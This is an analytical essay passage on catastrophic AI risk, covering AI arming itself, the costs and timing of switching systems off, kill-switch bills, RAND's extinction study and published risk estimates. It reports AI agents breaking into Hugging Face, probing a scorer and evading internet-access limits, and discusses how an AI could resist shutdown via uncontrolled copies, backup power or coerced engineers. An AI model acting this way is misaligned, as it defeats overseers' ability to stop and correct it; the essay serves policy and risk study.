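Turchin and Denkenberger extend the idea of instrumental goals. A self-improving AI probably has rivals, such as other AI projects and governments that might shut it down. Physical or digital weapons would help it defeat, deter or bargain with them. Even an AI with good aims might therefore arm itself, just as a peaceful country keeps an army. They expect the strength of this tendency to depend on how quickly the AI improves and how many rivals it has.

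In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger say the danger is greatest after the first self-improving AI appears and before one AI, or a group of them, holds global power. During this period the AI is somewhat more capable than people but not yet secure, so it has to fight for survival. They list as a separate risk an AI that shares a malevolent organisation's aims and serves it as a "universal weapon".

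The weakest premise is that the AI would see its rivals as threats and prefer arming to the alternatives. Gathering weapons is expensive and hard to hide, and it could provoke the attack the AI fears. If people can't do without the AI's services, their dependence may protect it better than weapons would, because they would hurt themselves by destroying it. Gallow found no general tendency to acquire resources, which also counts against a general drive to acquire weapons. The argument also depends on the AI thinking about its own long-term survival, but several of the agents in the Hugging Face attack volunteered for experiments that could end their runs.

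Turchin and Denkenberger add that military and AI development may merge, since an army could give an AI money, computers and weapons sooner than a private company could. The AI would then have weapons even if it had no goal of acquiring them.

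## Why switching the system off may be hard

An army that has armed an AI, or a hospital that lets one run its wards, may still be able to switch it off. Someone has to notice the danger, decide that stopping the system is worth the disruption, and have the legal power and practical means to stop it in time. Depending on the system makes the decision to stop it harder, even if the switch works.

### How sure people need to be

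Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, H the harm that stopping it would avert, and C the cost of stopping it. Stopping pays on average if p × H is greater than C, so the lowest probability at which it makes sense to stop is

p = C / H

The table uses invented numbers, with H fixed at 1,000.

| How much people rely on the system | C | Confidence needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| A few offices use it and can work without it | 10 | 1% |
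| Many companies use it and their fallbacks are slow | 100 | 10% |
| Essential services use it and have little else | 300 | 30% |

The system is equally dangerous in every row. An official who saw a 5% chance of disaster would reasonably stop it in the first row and leave it running in the other two. If C were larger than H, it would make sense to leave the system on even if it were certain to cause disaster. Kaczynski imagined such a case in the passage Joy quoted, where turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

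The harm from switching off an AI system also depends on whether the service that uses it has a safe way to stop. A laboratory that uses AI to search for new drugs could stop for a week, just as a train driver who loses the signals can halt on the track. A power grid that needs adjustments every second is more like an aircraft, which can't halt in mid-air.

The people who decide whether to shut the system down may not bear all the consequences. Suppose that for society the loss from a shutdown (C) is 100 and the harm if the system proves dangerous (H) is 1,000, so society should stop the system once the probability of that harm reaches 10%. If the developer would bear 60 of the loss, mostly in lost sales, but only 200 of the harm, it has reason to wait until the probability reaches 30%. This is an argument for letting a public authority order a shutdown. But officials are also biased toward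 waiting, because voters will blame them for a blackout they ordered and may never learn of the disaster it prevented.

### Stopping in time

Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention can still work. Sienicki and Sienicki don't put this as a formula, but it amounts to a condition on time:

T(notice) + T(decide) + T(act) < T(harm)

Even ordinary software can be hard to switch off when its owner wants to stop it. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital began buying and selling shares by mistake. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When staff did step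 in, they didn't know what to switch off, and they made the losses worse by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

The Hugging Face break-in had been over for a week when OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

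When society depends on a system, operators need more confidence that it is dangerous before they switch it off, so they have to spend longer gathering evidence. Suppose the harm takes eight hours to complete, and operators notice something odd after two, when they think there is a 1% chance of danger. Each further hour of investigation doubles the odds, and switching off takes an hour. If they need only 1% confidence, they can have the system off after three hours. If they need 30%, they have to investigate for another 5.4 hours, so the system is not off until 8.4 hours, after the harm is complete.

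Waiting can also raise the threshold, and so make further waiting more reasonable, because stopping can't avert harm that has already happened. If C is 300 and 600 of the original 1,000 has already been lost, H falls to 400 and the operators need 75% confidence to justify stopping, up from 30%.

Shutting a system down too readily also does harm. People who shut it down whenever they see a 5% chance of danger will be wrong about 19 times out of 20 in cases right at that threshold. Each shutdown incurs the loss C, and after several false alarms their colleagues may stop listening to them.

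### Cutting off the electricity

Cutting the power is the obvious last resort. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, concludes that if American officials decided tomorrow that an AI had escaped its operator's control, neither the federal government nor a state could lawfully cut its power fast enough.

They place a power cut at the end of a series of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most expensive.

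| Response | Who would act | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its access to other systems | Developer or cloud company | Records of its access are incomplete |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
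| Force a disconnection from the internet | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre operator | Many private companies have to act, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cut the grid connection | Electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the computers are abroad |

Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized company that licenses a developer's model, adapts it and runs it in rented data-centre space. The system starts breaking into hospitals and utilities. The developer can't switch it off, because the licence gave it no control over the adapted version or the machines. The company doesn't realise anything is wrong. If no private firm will act, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. Colgan and colleagues consider the electricity grid a weak backstop at best.

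Part of the difficulty is that data centres are built to survive power cuts, because customers pay for uninterrupted service. Batteries take over at once and diesel generators start soon afterwards. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In July 2024 a fault on a high-voltage line led data centres in the eastern United States to switch to their own supplies, and the grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's *Incident Review* (2025).

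A data centre with two days of diesel for its generators could keep running for two days after the electricity company cut it off. Officials could order the operator to turn off the generators too, but an operator willing to obey that order could turn off the computers instead.

Officials would also have to find where the system is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a dangerous model could run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and less conspicuous than those able to train it. Cutting the power to a shared data centre would shut down every other customer's systems there, which might include a hospital's records.

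Colgan and colleagues considered only American law and the sites where leading models are in use. They left out international cooperation, controls on the model itself and the general security of the grid. They also assumed that the system was moderately dangerous and couldn't quickly start again somewhere else. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might quickly set the legal obstacles aside, but generators would still be supplying the sites with power.

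Most of this is unnecessary if the developer cooperates. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June without anyone having to cut the power.

### The bills in Congress

Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals are mostly about who should decide to stop a system and too little about how to stop it. American lawmakers introduced several such proposals in 2026.

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the US House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them to others had earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests,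 cut off its users and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident.

The Department of Homeland Security could then order a company to slow, restrict or stop its system. The company would carry out the order itself, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that there would be no single button in a government building. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while it waited for an answer. It could later go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, about half of what Anthropic pays each day to rent one data centre in Memphis, so a large developer might be able to afford to disobey for a while.

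The bill only partly addresses the time condition. The department could give an emergency order only after deciding that an incident had occurred. Some listed incidents, such as interference with a shutdown instruction, could happen before anyone was hurt, but another requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Fifteen days is also a long time to wait for a report, since only nine passed between the start of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably involved.

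The bill would require the department to consider gradual measures, backup systems and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident, and that part of the bill doesn't mention the damage a shutdown could do.

The bill may not cover the break-in that prompted it, because the break-in began during a test and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this doubt, and adds that OpenAI had not released the model involved. A lawyer could argue that the test was over once the agents reached another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing".

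On 26 November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors have to reintroduce any unfinished bill. His prospects may improve in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and that Lieu will join the party's House leadership in January.

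The AI Emergency Button Act is simpler. Republican senator John Kennedy's bill would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, which the company would control. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill. A single senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul did, so the Senate has not voted the idea down. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, and that Kennedy refused because this would cause more delay. On 24 September Tom Kean Jr, another Republican, introduced a bill of the same name in the House.

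An organisation can't switch off an AI agent it doesn't know about. The Stop Rogue AI Act, sponsored by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, addresses this more basic problem. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reported the bill on 3 September, and ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* dates its introduction to 15 September. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for finding agents on a network, verifying who built them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. The institute normally publishes guidance and leaves enforcement to others, so the effect on a hospital would depend on whether its regulator, insurer or customers insisted on the standards.

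In November the same two sponsors introduced another bill that would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models for up to 60 days before their release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. C is lowest before release because no customer relies on the model yet.

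### The harm a shutdown could do

Senator Paul objected that AI will soon be everywhere in the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Gary Barlet, of the security company Illumio, told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt work, and that officials could cause economic harm if they ordered shutdowns too readily or without clear standards. Office workers coped with the chatbot outages of 3 September, but those lasted hours, while an emergency order might last weeks.

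This is a stronger objection to using a switch than to having one. An unused switch has few drawbacks, and having one lets an official decide whether C is too high to use it. According to a supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, no law today guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

But an off switch can also be dangerous. If one command can stop the AI in every hospital, an intruder might steal access to that command, or a government might use it to punish a company or another country. Spreading control among several people makes such abuse harder but also slows an emergency stop.

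Many organisations seem poorly prepared for either. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells security software, so it benefits if customers are worried. An untested method might also still work. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, said smaller companies are more at risk because they have less money to spread across several models.

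### The pauses of 2026

If competition made stopping impossible, leading developers would never have paused. In 2026 they did so several times.

In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

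In September OpenAI went further, saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this to 20 September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press connected it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

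OpenAI's August pauses ended within weeks, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after the largest training run restarted. OpenAI gave no end date for the September pause, saying instead that training would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Only OpenAI can judge whether it has met that condition.

These decisions cost the companies money, and they count against the idea that competitors can never stop. But pausing development has a much lower C than withdrawing a service. No hospital relied on GPT-6.1 Astra, so none needed a fallback when OpenAI shelved it. A developer can save a half-trained model and resume training later. It can also decide alone, without warning or compensating thousands of customers.

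Withdrawing a product can be hard even when a replacement is ready. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and many users complained that they missed the old model. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It hadn't removed GPT-4o for safety reasons, so a developer withdrawing a dangerous model might hold out longer. But that developer might also face angrier customers if, unlike GPT-4o's users, they depended on the model for essentials such as electricity.

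The suspension of Fable 5 took the model away from its users, but only three days after its release. No developer has yet had to withdraw a model for safety reasons after essential services had relied on it for years.

### Making it cheaper to stop

Shutting the system down is justified when confidence that it is dangerous exceeds C/H, where C is the cost of the shutdown and H is the harm it would prevent. Lowering C therefore lets people act on weaker evidence. Suppose a shutdown lasts 20 hours and being without the service costs 15 an hour, so C is 300. If a fallback starts after two hours and reduces the cost to 2 an hour for the remaining 18, C falls to 66. With H at 1,000, the confidence needed falls from 30% to 6.6%.

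People can also stop a system in stages. An electricity company might first stop the AI from operating switches but let it keep forecasting demand. If this step costs 20 units and would prevent 800 units of harm, it is worth taking when the company is more than 2.5% confident that the harm would otherwise occur. But a cautious first step may be too small, leaving the company less time for the next one.

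Stock exchanges already restrict trading in stages. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day. The 7% limit halted trading on four days in March 2020. The exchanges had agreed the limits in advance, so nobody had to spend time arguing about whether to stop. The operator of an AI system could likewise decide beforehand which warning signs will trigger which restrictions, though misalignment is much harder to measure than a share index.

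Electricity companies also cut off customers in stages to save the rest of the grid. In February 2021, when a freeze disabled power stations in Texas, the grid operator ordered the largest controlled power cuts in American history. The cuts prevented a complete collapse, but more than 4.5 million people lost power, some of them for days. The federal inquiry *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021) found that most of the natural gas facilities it surveyed had not been listed as critical. Power companies cut off some of them, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations. A staged shutdown of AI could go wrong similarly if nobody had listed what depended on it, so Guccione advises organisations to start with such an inventory.

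The Baltic states deliberately lowered C over many years. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had inherited power grids that were synchronised with Russia's and controlled from Moscow, and they feared that Russia could use the connection against them. They spent about €1.6 billion on new lines and equipment to stabilise their own grids. In April 2023 Lithuania rehearsed by running its grid alone for several hours. On 8 February 2025 all three countries disconnected from the Russian system, and the next day they joined the continental European grid without interrupting supply to customers. A sudden separation ten years earlier could have caused blackouts.

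They knew exactly what they were leaving and could choose the day. A hospital that has to stop using an AI in an emergency will have neither advantage, so it needs to practise while nothing is wrong, for example by working without the AI for one shift each month. Staff would keep some of their skills, and managers would find out which tasks nobody remembers how to do. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, already requires something similar of banks and other financial companies, which must have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their important work.

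A second supplier also lowers C if it doesn't share the first one's fault. When OpenAI threatened to cut off Cursor, programmers could turn to Claude. An emergency order against one developer would leave its rivals' models running, but a shared flaw might force officials to stop several at once. The hospital would then have to rely on its own staff again.

Rehearsing a shutdown is also risky. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether its slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in a blackout. Operators had switched off some of the safety systems for the test. A hospital can limit the risk by starting with one ward on a quiet day and keeping the AI ready to take over again. A power grid that no longer works without its AI has no similarly easy first test.

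## Whether the harm could become a global catastrophe

If a power grid can't run without its AI and the AI fails, a whole country could lose heat, water and hospital care, and many people could die. Its neighbours could still send help, and the survivors could rebuild. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Existential risk is the subset that threatens humanity's long-term potential.

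Other writers use a lower threshold for a catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar's benchmark is the 2004 tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, or one in 28,000 people then alive. Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe of that size is therefore only weak evidence that it could end humanity.

### Three kinds of permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes. A collapse is irreversible if the survivors can never rebuild a viable civilisation, even one unlike today's. People can be permanently disempowered even while they are numerous and comfortable.

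Someone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill even people in remote villages that grow their own food. Disempowerment could happen without any deaths, so someone who predicts it has to explain instead why people could never regain control of their decisions.

For a disaster that begins with one failure, Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence that the failure would spread, that nobody would contain it, and that the survivors couldn't recover. The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence that a failure can spread, but also that people can recover from one, because nearly all the affected computers were working again within a week.

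Containment can fail even when a country still has the people and equipment it needs for repairs. After a blackout, it may still have engineers, spare transformers and manuals but no way to phone the engineers, which slows repairs to both the power grid and the phone network.

Recovery is the hardest outcome to rule out. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people within about five years, yet kingdoms, universities and trade survived. People in a modern city might find it harder to recover, because the city holds only a few days' food and gets the rest by lorry, while most medieval Europeans lived beside the fields that fed them. But people today know far more about medicine and engineering. Even if they hadn't recovered after fifty years, they might still do so later.

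Sienicki and Sienicki keep these questions apart with some probability accounting, which in simplified form is

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(gradual)

Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe. P(gradual) is the chance of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe, for example through the slow disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. With invented figures of 10% for a catastrophe, 95% for Q and 1% for P(gradual), the total chance of reaching one of the three outcomes is 1.5%. If stores of food and seeds raised Q to 99%, the total would fall to 1.1%, but P(gradual) would stay at 1%.

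Q can also mislead people who look at it alone. Suppose ten catastrophes are equally likely and survivors could recover from nine, so Q is 90%. If governments prevent five of those nine, survivors could recover from four of the remaining five, and Q falls to 80% even though the world has become safer.

This analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate a probability. Readers can use it to notice when an argument has skipped from "the failure would spread" to "nobody would recover", but a government can't use it to judge whether Q is closer to 50% or 99.9%. Its standard for permanence is also hard to meet in advance, because nobody can observe a permanent loss until it is too late to prevent it. The lack of proof that a loss would be permanent is therefore a reason to doubt confident predictions of doom, but it is little evidence of safety.

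### RAND's attempt to find a way to extinction

Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied the most extreme of these outcomes, human extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

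RAND researchers examined three threats that people commonly regard as existential. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusion on each.

| Threat | What RAND concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | It couldn't say whether extinction was likely, and couldn't rule it out |
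| Deliberate heating of the climate | It called this a true extinction threat, but found it unclear how AI would help to bring it about |

Human extinction would be hard to cause, mainly because so few survivors could revive the species. Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually do it, and that even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 alive. Communities would also isolate themselves once they saw what was happening.

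RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of causing it, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. In these three scenarios, extinction wasn't plausible unless someone or something deliberately sought it, and even then the obstacles were considerable. An accident like the cracked dam could therefore kill a great many people but is unlikely to kill everyone. However, Vermeer thinks someone could build an AI that has all four, perhaps without meaning to.

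One convincing scenario would have refuted the study's hypothesis, and RAND called the climate scenario a potential falsification. But finding every scenario unconvincing would not have confirmed the hypothesis, since there may always be another that nobody thought of. The study is therefore more useful as a list of obstacles than as a conclusion that every attempt would fail.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, criticized RAND's choice of scenarios. It saw no reason why a future AI should limit itself to three methods, and little sense in people trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. It also argued that a conqueror seldom needs to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's population.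 Once an AI had control, the nonprofit argued, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads RAND's study as covering all existential risk, but as a reader replied under the post, RAND had deliberately confined itself to extinction. In the Dutch example, the German army had been fighting in the country for four days before the raid, so the bombing alone didn't win the war. The occupation ended five years later, when other countries' armies drove the Germans out. An AI that had taken over everywhere would face no outside army, but supporters of the argument would still have to show how it could hold power forever.

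### Why an AI might need to keep people alive

Today's AI most obviously lacks the last of RAND's four abilities. It needs people to operate the power stations that supply its electricity, repair the buildings that house it, and make its chips. If it destroyed society, it would soon stop running.

A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, develops this objection. It estimates that an AI chip lasts about five to seven years. Replacing it requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with a few key companies at each stage in different parts of the world. Much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads and is passed on through years of practice, so even rival companies struggle to copy it. An AI that killed those engineers would need skills it had never tried in order to keep running.

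That bet could be bad even for a very capable system. Suppose survival depends on 20 separate skills, such as refining metals and repairing turbines, and the AI has an independent 95% chance of managing each one at the first attempt. Its chance of managing all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

An AI could improve its odds by practising, but AI Impacts points out that people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice bad intentions.

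*Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs the reasoning of optimists and pessimists about AI, records a stronger version of this argument. One speaker holds that superintelligence will arrive before AI can sustain itself, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would stop running and some people would survive.

Automation could remove the obstacle, however. If robots come to run the power stations and chip factories, an AI could keep running without the people who used to work there. It could practise this work openly, because companies would be using it for that. Society would also become more dependent on the AI, since each job that passes from a person to a machine leaves fewer people able to take over and makes the AI less reliant on people.

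The AI might also need fewer people than the objection assumes. It could persuade or force a limited number of engineers to keep working, though AI Impacts thinks it would be hard to win over everyone with the necessary skills in many countries. A reader of the post complained that it overstated the difficulties because it was written without trying to solve them as the AI would. For instance, a system might get by for years on a small share of today's chips.

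A system might also not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that an AI with no long-term goals has less reason to seize power, but it accepts that some people kill others and then themselves. A system could also care about its survival and misjudge the risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face put great effort into learning about a scorer that wasn't checking what they expected it to check.

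The objection also covers only one of the three causes of the shift. A faulty program could black out a continent without any calculation about its own survival. A human attacker may not care whether the AI survives, and a few may not care whether they survive themselves. Where the objection does hold, the AI's need for people may protect their lives more than their freedom, because an AI that needs engineers has a reason to keep them alive and working, but no reason to let them vote on what it does.

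### One blow or many

RAND's scenarios and the takeover its critics fear each center on a single decisive attack. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this decisive risk, which she defines as an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or permanently reduces humanity's potential. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

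The smaller disruptions include false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, which people usually discuss separately from human extinction. None of them would end civilisation by itself. But a country whose citizens distrust official announcements will find it harder to run an evacuation, and one that has just paid to recover from three cyberattacks has less money to deal with a fourth. Bales reasons similarly in his polycrisis model.

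A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of spare capacity. Each disruption uses up d units, and people restore r of them before the next one. After n disruptions it has

100 − n × (d − r)

units left. If d is 10 and r is 8, thirty disruptions bring it down to 40. A shock of 50, which the society could have absorbed at the start, is now too much. If people restored all 10 units each time, the thirty-first disruption would be no more dangerous than the first. In the network model of Buldyrev and colleagues, two dependent systems also collapse suddenly once a shock is large enough. Here the size of shock that is large enough keeps shrinking.

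Puerto Rico's electricity grid shows how such a decline can end. Its owner had neglected maintenance for years and went bankrupt in July 2017. Hurricane Maria wrecked the grid that September, and some customers waited about eleven months for power. The storm would have badly damaged a well-maintained grid too, but the outages would probably have been shorter.

Disruptions can also make a society stronger when people learn from them. CrowdStrike, for example, began sending its updates to a few customers first because of the 2024 outage. Whether AI wears down resilience therefore depends on whether people repair and learn faster than new problems arrive. Tracking how long hospitals and utilities take to recover from each incident would partly test this. Growing recovery times would strengthen the accumulative argument, even if no single incident is serious.

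Kasirzadeh's hypothesis still needs an explanation of why the collapse would be permanent. Puerto Rico recovered with help from thousands of workers from the American mainland, and Spain restarted its grid in 2025 with help from France and Morocco. A collapse that reached every country at once would leave nobody outside to help, so recovery would be slower and less certain. But some regions would probably be hit less hard than others and could help their neighbours later.

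The two kinds of risk can combine, since a society that has used up its reserves on many small crises is more vulnerable to an attacker, whether human or AI. Kasirzadeh thinks the distinction could reconcile people who worry about AI's social harms with people who worry about extinction, because on the accumulative view social harms can contribute to extinction.

### Multiplying the steps together

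The best-known estimate of the probability of a chain of this kind is Carlsmith's, in his 2022 paper on power-seeking AI. He divided the argument into six steps that would all have to happen by 2070, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that plans and understands power, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
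| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it aligned is much harder than making a misaligned version that still looks attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

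Carlsmith's estimate was about 5% when he first published it in 2021, and he had raised it to more than 10% by 2022. These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Someone who thinks the events of 2026 have settled the first two steps could set both to 100%, and multiplying the remaining four would give about 10%. Others would say that current systems still fall short of what the first step describes.

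The number also isn't an estimate for the six-step claim about dependence, because Carlsmith's argument doesn't require society to rely on the AI or the AI to improve itself. The argument leaves out attacks by people and disempowerment by AI that does what its owners want.

A standard criticism of such chains is that they can hide overconfidence. A person who gives six steps 90% each may feel modest about each estimate, but is claiming a 53% chance that all six hold. Small errors in the same direction also compound. If each of Carlsmith's first five figures were ten percentage points lower, his answer would fall from about 5% to about 2%, and if each were ten points higher, it would rise to about 12%.

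Another criticism is that anyone can make a claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Carlsmith gives 40% to the step in which the AI's power grows until people are permanently disempowered. Suppose a critic splits this into ten smaller steps and cautiously gives each 80%. The product is about 11%, even though nothing about the world has changed. Each step would need about 91% to keep the original 40%, and people are often reluctant to give estimates that high.

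Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance of clearing each, and put his overall chance at 2%. Trump won the nomination. The hurdles weren't independent, because a candidate who had cleared the first four had already shown that the reasons for doubting him were wrong. Carlsmith does estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, which avoids this error in principle, but it is hard to imagine having already been wrong several times and to revise the next estimate accordingly.

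Some of these criticisms imply that a chain's estimate is too high and others that it is too low, so no fixed correction will work for every chain. But a forecaster can also estimate the probability of the final outcome directly and look for the reason if the two estimates disagree. It also helps to add the probabilities of other routes to the same outcome, which a single chain leaves out.

### How far the estimates differ

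People in the field often call their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The article collects several well-known estimates. The table adds Hubinger's and Carlsmith's, and two from *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), which reports on a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The tournament's superforecasters had strong records of predicting shorter-term events.

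| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "Doom" |
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | "Doom" |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Joseph Carlsmith | over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| AI experts in the tournament (median) | 3% | Extinction by 2100 |
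| Superforecasters (median) | 0.38% | Extinction by 2100 |

The highest figure is more than 260 times the lowest, but the figures are not all answers to the same question. In the tournament, "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. The same people's median estimates were at least four times higher when the question was whether AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, rising from 3% to 12% among the experts and from 0.38% to 2.1% among the superforecasters.

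Estimates of the risk also depend on the time horizon. In a later project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon and how completely things would go wrong.

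Surveys reach more people but don't remove these problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which just over half put the chance that a failure to control AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. The median answer was 10%. Other respondents estimated the chance of AI causing such an outcome in any way, and their median was 5%. It should have been at least as high as the first median, because the broader event includes the narrower one. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the danger easier to picture.

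The survey dates from 2023 and the tournament from 2022, so neither shows what researchers think after the incidents of 2026. The people who publish their own p(doom) aren't a random sample, since someone who thinks the question is silly is unlikely to give one. According to Axios, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, says that any figure is a wild guess, but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, who has given figures himself, also described them as guesses based on "gut feeling".

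There is more agreement about the present. Axios reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged current systems incapable of making humanity lose control. To do that, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. The report came out several months before AI agents worked together for days to attack Hugging Face.

The size of the estimate matters most for precautions that require large sacrifices. A 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, so a superforecaster has good reason to support measures that require little sacrifice. Vermeer, who is sceptical of extinction forecasts, recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance and more AI safety research, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone. He opposes shutting down AI development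 because people would lose benefits they value in order to avoid a very uncertain disaster. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could agree with him about those benefits and still support a shutdown.
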